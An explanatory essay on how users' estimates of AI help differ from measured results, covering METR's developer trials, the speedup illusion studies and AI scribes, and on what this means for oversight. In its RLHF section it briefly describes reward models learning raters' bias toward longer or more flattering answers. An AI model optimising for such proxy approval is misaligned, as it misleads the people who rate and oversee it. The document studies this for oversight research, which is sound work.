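# How well users judge the help they get from AI, and what that means for human oversight

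## What it means to judge how much an AI helps

People who work with an AI system judge its help as they go. They may decide that it saved them an hour, that its answer is right, or that its draft is good enough to send. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and computer code, and carry out longer tasks. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to compare users' judgements of this help with what researchers can measure.

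The comparison also matters to people other than the user. AI developers train their models on people's opinions of the output, companies survey staff about how much AI speeds them up, and many safety procedures end with a person approving what an AI has produced. Human oversight of AI, meaning people's ability to notice when a system is wrong and to correct or stop it, therefore depends partly on how good these judgements are.

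### The missing half of the comparison

The *benefit of assistance* is the difference between how a task went with AI and how the same task would have gone without it. It can be measured in minutes, errors, marks or money, and it can be negative. A *self-assessment* is a person's own estimate of that benefit or of the quality of their AI-assisted work.

The definition has a standard form in statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to a control c, as Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), which is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment minus the outcome if the same unit gets the control instead. Here the unit is one person doing one task on one occasion, the treatment is having the AI, and the control is not having it. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."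 For example, a lawyer who drafts a contract clause with an AI in forty minutes can time that draft, but can't observe how long the clause would have taken without the AI.

Drafting the clause again by hand would not show how long it would have taken without AI, because the lawyer has already seen a finished version. For the same reason, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, timed different people with and without AI on the same short tasks. Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that cases are alike. If today's clause resembles one that took ninety minutes last month, the lawyer might conclude that the AI saved fifty minutes. People reason this way all the time, and often well, but the assumption cannot be tested. The other way is to give the treatment in some cases and not in others, then compare the averages. Becker, Rush and colleagues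 (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, using a simulated coin flip to decide which programming tasks allowed AI. Such an average is informative about the group, but it does not show how much any one user gained on a particular task.

A self-assessment of AI help is partly a guess about something that did not happen, because it compares working with the AI to working alone. People can misjudge either one. For time, Yu and colleagues compare the saving people predict (predicted time alone minus predicted time with AI) with the actual saving (actual time alone minus actual time with AI). The *perception gap* is the estimated benefit minus the measured benefit, in the same unit. It can be positive because people overestimate how long they would take alone or because they underestimate how long they take with AI.

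"Without AI" can also mean more than one thing, because people who get an AI tool change which tasks they do. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in a note on task substitution (METR, 2026). An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (packaged changes to a program, ready for review), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now does four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the work lies between the two. The gaps widen when AI speeds up one kind of task more. If a pull request falls from five hours to one, the gains in METR's example are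 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks, and all three figures are correct. METR calls a job that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task", and a day full of such jobs shows an enormous speed-up but produces little of value.

The wording of a question matters a great deal. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) asked staff how many times faster they had finished that day's AI-assisted work than they would have without the AI, so the comparison covers the tasks they did with AI. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value, the median answer for speed was a factor of 3, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2. Two of the value questions were meant to be near mirror images, but their answers still differed noticeably.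 Some apparent misjudgement may come from respondents answering a different question from the one the researcher measured, so a fair test has to use the same baseline for the user's estimate and the researcher's measurement.

### Four judgements that come apart

The question "Did the AI help?" usually combines at least four judgements: how much time the AI saved, whether the output is correct, how good the user's own contribution was, and what the user learned. Each requires different evidence. To judge time saved, users have to time the work and compare it with how long it would have taken without the AI. To judge correctness, they need an answer key or a careful check, but no counterfactual. To judge their own contribution, they have to separate it from the AI's by imagining the product without one or the other. Learning shows up only later, when the person tries the task alone.

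Suppose an analyst has an AI write a script to merge two customer lists. The job takes her half an hour, while equally skilled colleagues need about ninety minutes by hand. She correctly says the AI saved her an hour. But she mistakenly believes the merged list is complete. The script silently dropped every customer whose name has an accent. She is right that she came up with the rule for spotting duplicates, and that this was the hard part of the job. She also thinks she could now write such a script herself, but when she tries next month without AI, she can't.

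The judgements also affect one another. If the analyst later spends three hours restoring the missing customers, she loses more time than the hour she saved, and her estimate was right only if the task is taken to end when she handed over the list.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI and self-judgement, argues that AI weakens the link between the quality of a piece of work and the skill of the person who made it. Without tools, people can infer skill from output, including their own skill. With AI, a novice can produce work that looks expert, so the inference fails. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) applies this to students, who have to judge both whether the help gets the exercise done and whether they could do it unaided afterwards. Success at the exercise is a poor guide to whether they could do it alone.

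### Calibration, bias, noise and discrimination

People can judge badly in different ways, and the differences matter for oversight. A person is well *calibrated* when their estimates match the measured results. For example, about 70% of the answers they call 70% likely to be right are right. *Bias* is the average error, or how far estimates are too high or too low overall. *Noise* is the scatter that remains after removing the bias. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell good cases from bad ones. *Miscalibration*, as used here, means a systematic difference between people's estimates and the measured results.

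*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives an example of poor calibration but perfect discrimination. A person answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She rates each correct answer 90% likely to be correct and each error 80% likely. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, but anyone who discarded the answers she rated below 85% would be left with only correct ones. Someone with the same 60% score who rates every answer 60% likely has no bias, but those ratings give no indication of which answers to check. The flat rater still gets a better Brier score (the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better), at 0.24 compared with 0.262.

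Which of the two makes the better reviewer depends on the job. Someone with time to recheck only a few outputs in a hundred needs discrimination, while a manager deciding whether the tool is worth paying for needs an unbiased total. Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall rating ("how good are you at this, from 1 to 10?") cannot separate the two abilities. Separating them requires a judgement on each case, compared with that case's outcome.

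Averaging the answers of more users reduces noise but not bias. Suppose an AI tool saves ten minutes on a task, but users believe on average that it saves thirty, and their answers have a standard deviation of twenty minutes. The bias b and the noise σ are then both twenty minutes. If n users answer independently, their average has variance σ²/n and expected squared error b² + σ²/n.

| Users averaged | Noise left in the average (minutes) | Bias (minutes) | Typical error, √(b² + σ²/n) (minutes) |
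|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 20.0 |

A company that surveyed 10,000 users could publish a figure of thirty minutes, with a margin of error under half a minute, when the true figure is ten.

Averaging is still useful. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that noise is common and that people neglect it. He gave the example of twelve insurance underwriters pricing the same risk. Averaging their prices removes the noise, but "you would be left with bias". Fiechter and Kornell (2021) found the same pattern in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*. They showed 63 people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. In the curve they fitted, the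 squared proportional error was about 0.145 for one person's guess and fell towards a floor of 0.045 as they averaged in more people. That floor is the shared bias, and adding more guessers would not lower it. Feedback did lower it. A new group first practised on twelve displays, learning the right answer after each one, and their floor was 0.003.

Counting asterisks is very different from judging an AI, but I do not think the contrast is specific to that task. The practice worked because someone could supply the right answer.

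A user who has just finished a task with AI gets no such correction, because they never see how long the task would have taken without it. Asking the same person in several ways doesn't solve this, since all the answers can share the same mistake. METR asked respondents its value question in three forms as a consistency check and found moderate agreement, but noted that it had little means of testing whether the perceptions matched reality.

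### Trust, overreliance and misreporting

Miscalibration is an error in what a person believes, and it is easy to confuse with trust, overreliance and misreporting. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system. *Overreliance* is a behavior, accepting AI output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. *Misreporting* is saying something other than what one believes.

Any of these problems can occur without the others. A programmer may think a tool saves thirty minutes when it saves ten, and still read every line it writes. A reviewer may know that one output in twenty is wrong and still approve the whole batch unread because the queue is long. Overestimating their own ability can even make people rely on AI less. Koch cites an experiment with 249 participants in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. An employee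 may misreport new software as wonderful when talking to the manager who chose it. Fleming and Lau raise the subtler possibility that someone rates their memory too highly because they are reluctant to give themselves a poor mark.

Anonymity may stop an employee from flattering the manager, but it won't help if the employee sincerely believes the thirty-minute figure.

### Where the judgements enter oversight

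Users are the nearest overseers of an AI because they read its answers and decide whether to use them, correct them or look further. To do this well, they need to distinguish good answers from bad ones in each case. They can fail by misjudging an answer or through *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself.

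A *feedback signal* is any user reaction that developers collect, usually in bulk, as evidence of quality, such as a thumbs-up, a preference between two answers or a satisfaction score. The best-known use of these signals is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more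 likely. The reward model does the scoring because people are too slow to rate every answer that training requires.

A common form of reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A two-point lead, for example, means an 88% chance of being preferred. Because only the difference between scores matters, training is unaffected if general enthusiasm for AI leads raters to overrate every answer by the same amount. But if they overrate one kind of answer even slightly, such as longer or more flattering answers, the reward model learns that error.

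Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", a measurable stand-in for what developers want. Developers now combine RLHF with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which suits problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and programming.

Institutions also use judgements, as self-reports and as sign-off. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has included staff surveys in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the card for Claude Mythos drew on a poll of 130 people. Such surveys are relevant to the safety question of how far AI is speeding up AI research itself. In sign-off, a named person approves an output or a release, and the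 institution treats the approval as evidence that somebody competent looked at it.

### The argument and what would defeat it

Put together, these pieces suggest an argument against relying on such oversight:

1. Users misjudge the benefit of AI assistance.
2. Their errors are systematic, and experience does not reliably correct them.
3. Oversight uses these judgements as evidence.
4. Acting on the judgements, or training a model on them, carries the error forward.
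5. So oversight of this kind is weaker than it looks.

Experiments would refute the claim that users misjudge how much an AI helps them if they asked users to estimate the benefit, measured the same quantity against the same baseline, and found that the two agreed. If the average estimate matched the average measured benefit, users would not be biased as a group, though individual estimates could still be far off. Consistent underestimation would count as misjudgement, just as overestimation would.

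The stronger claim, that users' errors are systematic, would be wrong if the errors went in all directions, because averaging would then remove most of the damage, or if the gap between perceived and actual help closed with practice. Both the length and the kind of practice matter. Yu and colleagues tested participants' judgement after two tasks, which gives much stronger evidence about a few minutes of use than about a year of it. The best evidence would come from people who alternate between working with and without AI for months and see how long their own tasks take.

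Documents can largely settle whether oversight uses these judgements in practice. If developers trained AI mainly on results that a program can check, and institutions based their decisions on measured outcomes rather than user surveys, users' mistaken judgements would matter little for oversight. The answer may well vary by field, since a program can test code more easily than advice.

Errors in judging an AI's help might also have no wider effect. They may cancel out when users compare two answers, a later test may catch them, or users who overrate the AI may still check its work as carefully as anyone else. Two findings would be strong evidence against the claim that these errors affect training and oversight. One is that models trained on ratings improve as much on independent measures of success as on the ratings themselves. The other is that reviewers who overrate an AI catch as many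 of its mistakes as reviewers who don't.

Even if all of this is true, the conclusion holds only if "judgement" means the same thing throughout, and it may not. Staff surveys rely on estimates of time or value, checking relies on judgements of correctness, and a thumbs-up mixes correctness with tone, speed and relief. Someone who is very bad at estimating time saved might be excellent at spotting a wrong diagnosis, so evidence about one kind of judgement doesn't necessarily apply to oversight that relies on another. Whether oversight is "weaker than it looks" also depends on how strong an institution thought it was. The argument matters less to an institution that already treats staff estimates as rough and approvals as fallible than to one that takes either at face value.

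## Time saved with AI: what users believe and what is measured

Time is the easiest part of AI assistance to check, because users' estimates can be compared directly with measured times. But few experiments have collected both from the same people on the same work, and METR's 2025 trial is still the clearest example. The experienced programmers in it believed that AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down.

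### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (programs whose code anyone may read and propose changes to). The developers had worked on their own project for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, the researchers randomly assigned each task, usually by a simulated coin flip, to be done with AI allowed or with AI prohibited.

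Studies that count lines of code or finished changes can show a gain when AI merely writes longer code, or when people split the same work into smaller pieces. This study avoided that problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly deciding which ones allowed AI. It measured the working time needed to get a change ready to merge into the project, including any corrections a reviewer asked for. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were close to the most capable models at the time. The developers earned $150 an hour however fast they worked. They finished 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

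The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Measured time instead increased by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Becker and colleagues also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists money for accurate predictions, but these outsiders were even further off, with the economists predicting a 39% reduction and the specialists 38%.

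For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures work out as follows:

| Whose figure | Change in time | Minutes with AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 | 39 |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | −38% | 62 | 38 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 | 24 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 | 20 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 | −19 |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers believed AI had saved them 20 minutes when it had added 19, so their estimates were off by 39 minutes. Their forecasts were off by 43 minutes, so a developer who set aside 76 minutes for the task would have needed 119.

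The 19% comes from a regression, log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε. T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase means β is about 0.17. The regression includes the forecast to correct for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder, and dividing their average time by that of the other tasks gives a slowdown of 34%.

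The developers timed their own work, but screen recordings largely support their logs. On the tasks where Becker and colleagues could compare the two, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the logs gave 24%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks also correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). So the developers knew roughly how long their tasks took, but they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it.

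The developers probably could not have noticed the slowdown from their own logs. The average developer finished eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without. The tasks varied widely in length, and forecasts of how long they would take without AI had a standard deviation of 80 minutes in one condition and 63 in the other. If one developer's tasks varied as much as everyone's did together, the difference between that developer's average times with and without AI would have a standard error of about 36 minutes. A 19% slowdown adds only about 20 minutes to a typical task. An effect that size shows up only when someone pools many people's records and adjusts for task difficulty.

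The developers were poor at forecasting how much time AI would save, but their forecasts were still useful for comparing tasks. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of a third or more.

The slowdown was measured in only 16 developers, and its size is uncertain. It could be as small as 2%, and the interval widens somewhat when the calculation accounts for the small number of developers. The gap between perceived and measured time is more certain, because even if the true slowdown were 2%, the developers' estimate would be 22 percentage points too favourable.

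The weakest part of the study is the estimate developers gave afterwards. Each developer answered the question once, in an exit survey, as a ratio of speeds (2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for half as fast). The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after the last task. Some people probably mix up "20% faster" with "20% less time", but that would only change a 20% saving to 17%, which can't explain a gap of 39 points. A bigger problem is that the estimate was so close to the forecast. The developers may have been repeating what they already believed about AI, with little reference to the tasks they had done. That would still be a misjudgement, but it would tell us little about how people interpret their own experience.

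### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but warned that the trial was too small to settle any one of them.

One apparent reason AI slowed the developers down was that they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. They lost more time on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced and needed no reference material. By contrast, a developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes) estimated that a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. The size and age of the projects also seem to have mattered. Developers reported that the AI handled large files badly and edited code it hadn't been asked to change. It also lacked access to what maintainers know but have never written down, such as which odd-looking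 line keeps an old version of the program working.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it.

The fifth factor was optimism. Nobody had to use the AI, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped and lost almost no time. They kept using it, presumably because they thought it was helping. If so, their misjudgement partly caused the slowdown.

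The developers may have knowingly given up some speed for comfort. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may also have done more work in the extra time. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better. Either explanation would make their decision to use AI more sensible, but their 20% estimate would still be wrong because the survey question was about time.

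Practice didn't obviously help. The slowdown was about the same throughout a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that expertise might help. After the paper came out, a second developer reported over 100 hours of prior Cursor use, correcting what they had first told the researchers. AI had slowed that developer down, and counting both together brings the gain to roughly zero.

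All of this links the slowdown to the conditions of that trial. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, freelance programmers were given a small self-contained task, building a very basic web server. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they were 56% faster with the tool, with an interval from 21% to 89%, and that less experienced programmers gained more. The two trials don't contradict each other, because their tasks were so different. Building a web server is close to the best case for an AI because hundreds of tutorials explain how to do it, while fixing a bug in a ten-year-old project that the programmer knows thoroughly was close to the worst case in early 2025.

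### The 2026 follow-up and newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents that make multi-step changes on their own. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for not trusting them.

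Returning developers took 18% less time per task with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, especially after the pay dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

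Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 95 minutes and the other two to 10 minutes. Over all ten, AI saves 220 minutes out of 1,000, or 22%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most from an experiment, it covers only the other eight and finds a saving of 5%. An experiment also underestimates the saving when the people who gain most from AI decline to take part.

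The developers withheld tasks based on how much they expected AI to help. In the first trial, such expectations were far too high but ranked tasks well, so the withheld tasks probably were ones where AI helps more than average, though nobody knows how much more. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound and its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. Other problems don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. Developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long the first task had taken, some reported that the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, and one completed none of the tasks where it wasn't.

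The first trial also had some selection of tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a LessWrong forum post, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for the same reason, along with large open-ended ones where AI might have saved more time. Some of the 19% may therefore reflect which tasks developers chose to submit. This matters less for the perception gap, because the developers' forecasts and the exit survey both covered the submitted tasks.

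The slowdown measured in 2025 does not apply to current tools. METR itself judged in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, gave every participant eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it did not measure the speedup over working without AI, but it shows how quickly any such measurement goes out of date.

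*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, which adopted AI coding tools at different times, to estimate the tools' effects. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the amount of software the firms produced did not increase as much. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes came back for revision. A programmer at such a firm could correctly report that an agent had saved an hour of coding, even though the time a colleague spent checking the result offset part of that saving.

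None of this newer work establishes whether people have become better judges of the time they save. METR's report on the second trial gives no average of the developers' own estimates to compare with the measured times. Even accurate estimates would not necessarily show better judgement. If the returning developers still believed that AI cut their time by 20%, and it now did cut it by 18%, their estimate would be almost exactly right because the tools had improved, not their judgement.

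### Simple tasks, and where the error comes from

METR's trial cannot show whether the developers misjudged their time with AI or their time without it. Yu and colleagues can separate these two errors, but for much smaller tasks. They ran three studies with 2,691 people in the United States and registered their plans before collecting data. The 24 tasks came in easy and harder versions, and ranged from adding 27 and 56 to summarising a 200-word article. All take less than five minutes without help. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

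In the second study, 600 people forecast how long tasks would take with and without AI. Another sample of 1,001 people did the tasks, with chance deciding who had to use the chatbot, while a hidden timer ran. The averages, in seconds, were:

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

Yu and colleagues call this a *speedup illusion* and define it by an inequality. Let t_H be the average time people take alone on a task and t_A the average time with AI, and put a hat on each for the average prediction. The illusion occurs when

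t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A,

that is, when the predicted saving exceeds the actual one. Rearranging shows where the error lies. The gap between the two savings equals (t̂_H − t_H) + (t_A − t̂_A), which here is 5.3 + 42.9 = 48.2 seconds. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from underestimating the time with AI. (One line of the paper prints the inequality for AI-assisted time the wrong way round, but the figures are clear: people predicted 43.3 seconds and took 86.2.) The small error about working alone was within the range of chance.

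On these tasks, people forecast their unaided time well but misjudged the time it takes to use the AI. This is surprising because someone working with AI can measure the time spent using it, but never observes how long the task would have taken without it.

The breakdown of that time suggests a reason. Yu and colleagues split it into writing the prompt, waiting for the model, and reading and using the answer. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds and reading and using the answer took 37.6, together nearly all of the 86.2 seconds. The wait was only 2.89 seconds, according to a shorter companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). So the chatbot is as fast as people imagine, but the user's own part takes up nearly all the time. The predicted 43.3 seconds for the whole task was less than the time spent writing the prompt.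 On the easy versions, this overhead outweighed any benefit, and people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 alone.

People do not seem to be this optimistic about help in general. When Yu and colleagues asked some participants to imagine help from another, highly intelligent participant, those participants predicted it would save them only about 11 seconds.

People also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save them. The researchers measured effort with a standard questionnaire on a seven-point scale, and defined an *offloading illusion* in the same way as for time, with effort E in place of time: Ê_H − Ê_A > E_H − E_A. People predicted that AI would reduce their effort by 0.90 points, but it reduced it by 0.62. They predicted the effort of working with AI almost exactly (1.76 predicted, 1.74 actual) but expected working alone to be harder than it was (2.66 predicted, 2.36 actual).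 By contrast, they overestimated the time AI would save because they expected working with it to be faster than it was.

The first study suggests that such beliefs affect what people do. When participants could choose, they used the chatbot on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. On the easy tasks, they used it 38% of the time, compared with a predicted 20%. Participants who used the chatbot were not measurably faster.

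Using AI did not correct the error either. In the third study, participants first did two tasks, with AI or alone, and then chose whether to use AI on two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, although people who used AI on the easy tasks took about seven seconds longer. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes the misjudgement worse. The evidence for this is weaker than for the illusion itself, because participants only rated their agreement with a statement and did not give a new estimate in seconds. Those who had started with AI were also more likely to have just used it on the easy tasks, and may have been defending their choice.

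A more basic limitation is that Yu and colleagues compared group averages rather than each person's predictions with that person's own times. They collected the two samples separately because familiarity with a task would distort how long it takes, although 307 people were in both. The comparison is good evidence that people overestimate the saving on average, but it does not show how the error is spread. The average would be the same whether everyone overestimated by 48 seconds or half were right and half overestimated by 96. The predictions also came before the work, so they are expectations of help rather than judgements of help received. Paid participants with nothing at stake may take more or less care over a prompt than someone who needs the answer.

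The illusion also appears on tasks where AI saves time. The companion paper covers 1,237 people and a similar set of 24 tasks. On the harder versions, AI saved about 26 seconds on average, and people still overestimated the saving. The size of the error did not depend on how often someone used AI. The two papers share their authors and much of their design, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. But it does show that the perception gap does not depend on AI being useless or harmful, whereas in METR's result the gap occurred together with a slowdown. If AI cuts a 100-minute job to 50 minutes and the user believes it took 30, the user is right that the AI helped a lot but overestimates the saving by 20 minutes.

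In the companion study, people also felt they put in less effort with AI, but they took about as long overall. The study suggests that users may mistake the ease for speed.

### Whether anyone estimates accurately

Few studies published since 2025 clearly show users accurately estimating or underestimating the time AI saves them. Two reviews of the programming literature find more favorable results in self-reports than in measurements. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), the largest gains are those reported by users or vendors and the lowest figures are independently measured effects, with about seventy percentage points between the extremes. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review from November, finds that positive effects are more common in people's perceptions than in objective measurements. These differences don't strictly show that users misjudge their own gains, because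 the self-reports and measurements come largely from different studies, with different tools and tasks. The second review counted 187 markers of productivity, of which a typical study used five, so much of the disagreement may arise because studies measure different things.

Studies that look like exceptions usually lack either users' estimates or measured times. For example, *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour. These engineers evidently do not assume that a tool they like must save them a lot of time. Nobody timed them, however, so it is unclear whether their estimates were accurate. METR's survey of technical workers also lacks measured times.

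*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares a survey with records of behaviour. In the survey, 82.3% of developers said that AI tools had made them more productive. In logs from their code editors, the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. The logs are consistent with the survey, which is mildly reassuring, but typing more is a poor measure of time saved and could even mean that the work took longer.

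Sometimes there is no unaided time to compare with, because people use current agents for work they would not otherwise have done. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, respondents described much of their agent use as work in unfamiliar code or on tasks they would otherwise have put off. A person who says the agent saved six hours on a job they would never have started may be answering honestly, but the question has no good answer. The survey's question about hours also left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated work, which shows up in Chen and Stratton's review data. Respondents who named a drawback of using agents, such as having to check the output, rated their overall productivity no lower than those who named none.

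Self-reports can also change sharply while the tools keep getting better. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, in surveys by the software company Atlassian. Developers may have become better at judging their savings, stopped noticing savings that had become routine, or taken on more ambitious work that filled the time. The two surveys may also have reached different people. Without measured hours for either year, there is no way to tell which year's answers were more accurate.

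## Perceived and measured benefit in medicine, law and office work

Outside programming, medicine is the best field for comparing users' reports with computer records, because doctors write their notes in electronic systems that log the time they spend. Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, a program that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the doctor to correct and sign. Law and office work have fewer studies that make this comparison, and the records there often measure something other than the time users think they have saved.

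### Medicine: less burden, but not always less time

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered 72,000 patient visits, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The main outcome was the change in time spent writing notes, taken from the record system. Physicians also answered questionnaires about burnout and workload.

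HealthDay's *AI-based ambient scribes may reduce physician documentation time, burnout* (2025) reports that physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those using DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Yet both groups felt less burdened. On the Physician Task Load scale, which runs from 0 to 400, scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, according to the systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance, but if relief came mainly from saving time, scores should have fallen much more with Nabla than with DAX Copilot.

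The DAX Copilot users could be right that their work felt less demanding even if they saved no time, because a task-load questionnaire measures only how demanding the work feels. METR, by contrast, asked its developers how much time AI had saved them, and their answers were wrong. A hospital would be making a mistake if it took the drop in burden as evidence of time saved and booked more patients into each day.

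An AI scribe can ease a doctor's workload even if she spends just as long on notes, because correcting a draft may take less effort than writing a note from memory, and the work can move to a better time of day. Suppose a doctor sees 18 patients and spends five minutes on each note. Without a scribe, she types while the patient talks and finishes the rest at home in the evening. With one, she looks at the patient, then corrects the draft before the next visit. Her notes take 90 minutes either way, but she would have good reason to prefer using the scribe. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one clinician describes being able to talk with patients without having to look at the computer screen.

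The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the reported relief may reflect what they expected from it, or disappointment among those who did not get one. The review also found that the effect on burnout varied so much between studies that there might be none in a new setting.

In a second randomised trial, clinicians' reported relief and logged time improved together. The trial used a stepped-wedge design: all clinicians eventually got the AI scribe, but in a random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians felt less exhausted and less detached from other people. They also spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on documentation, with no loss of note quality. Their sense of professional fulfilment rose only slightly, and the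 increase was not statistically significant, so they were not simply answering every question more favourably.

Results from studies without a control group tend to look more impressive. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, and clinicians reported less after-hours documentation. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* points out that clinicians who choose to try a scribe may differ from those who don't, which a before-and-after comparison cannot correct for.

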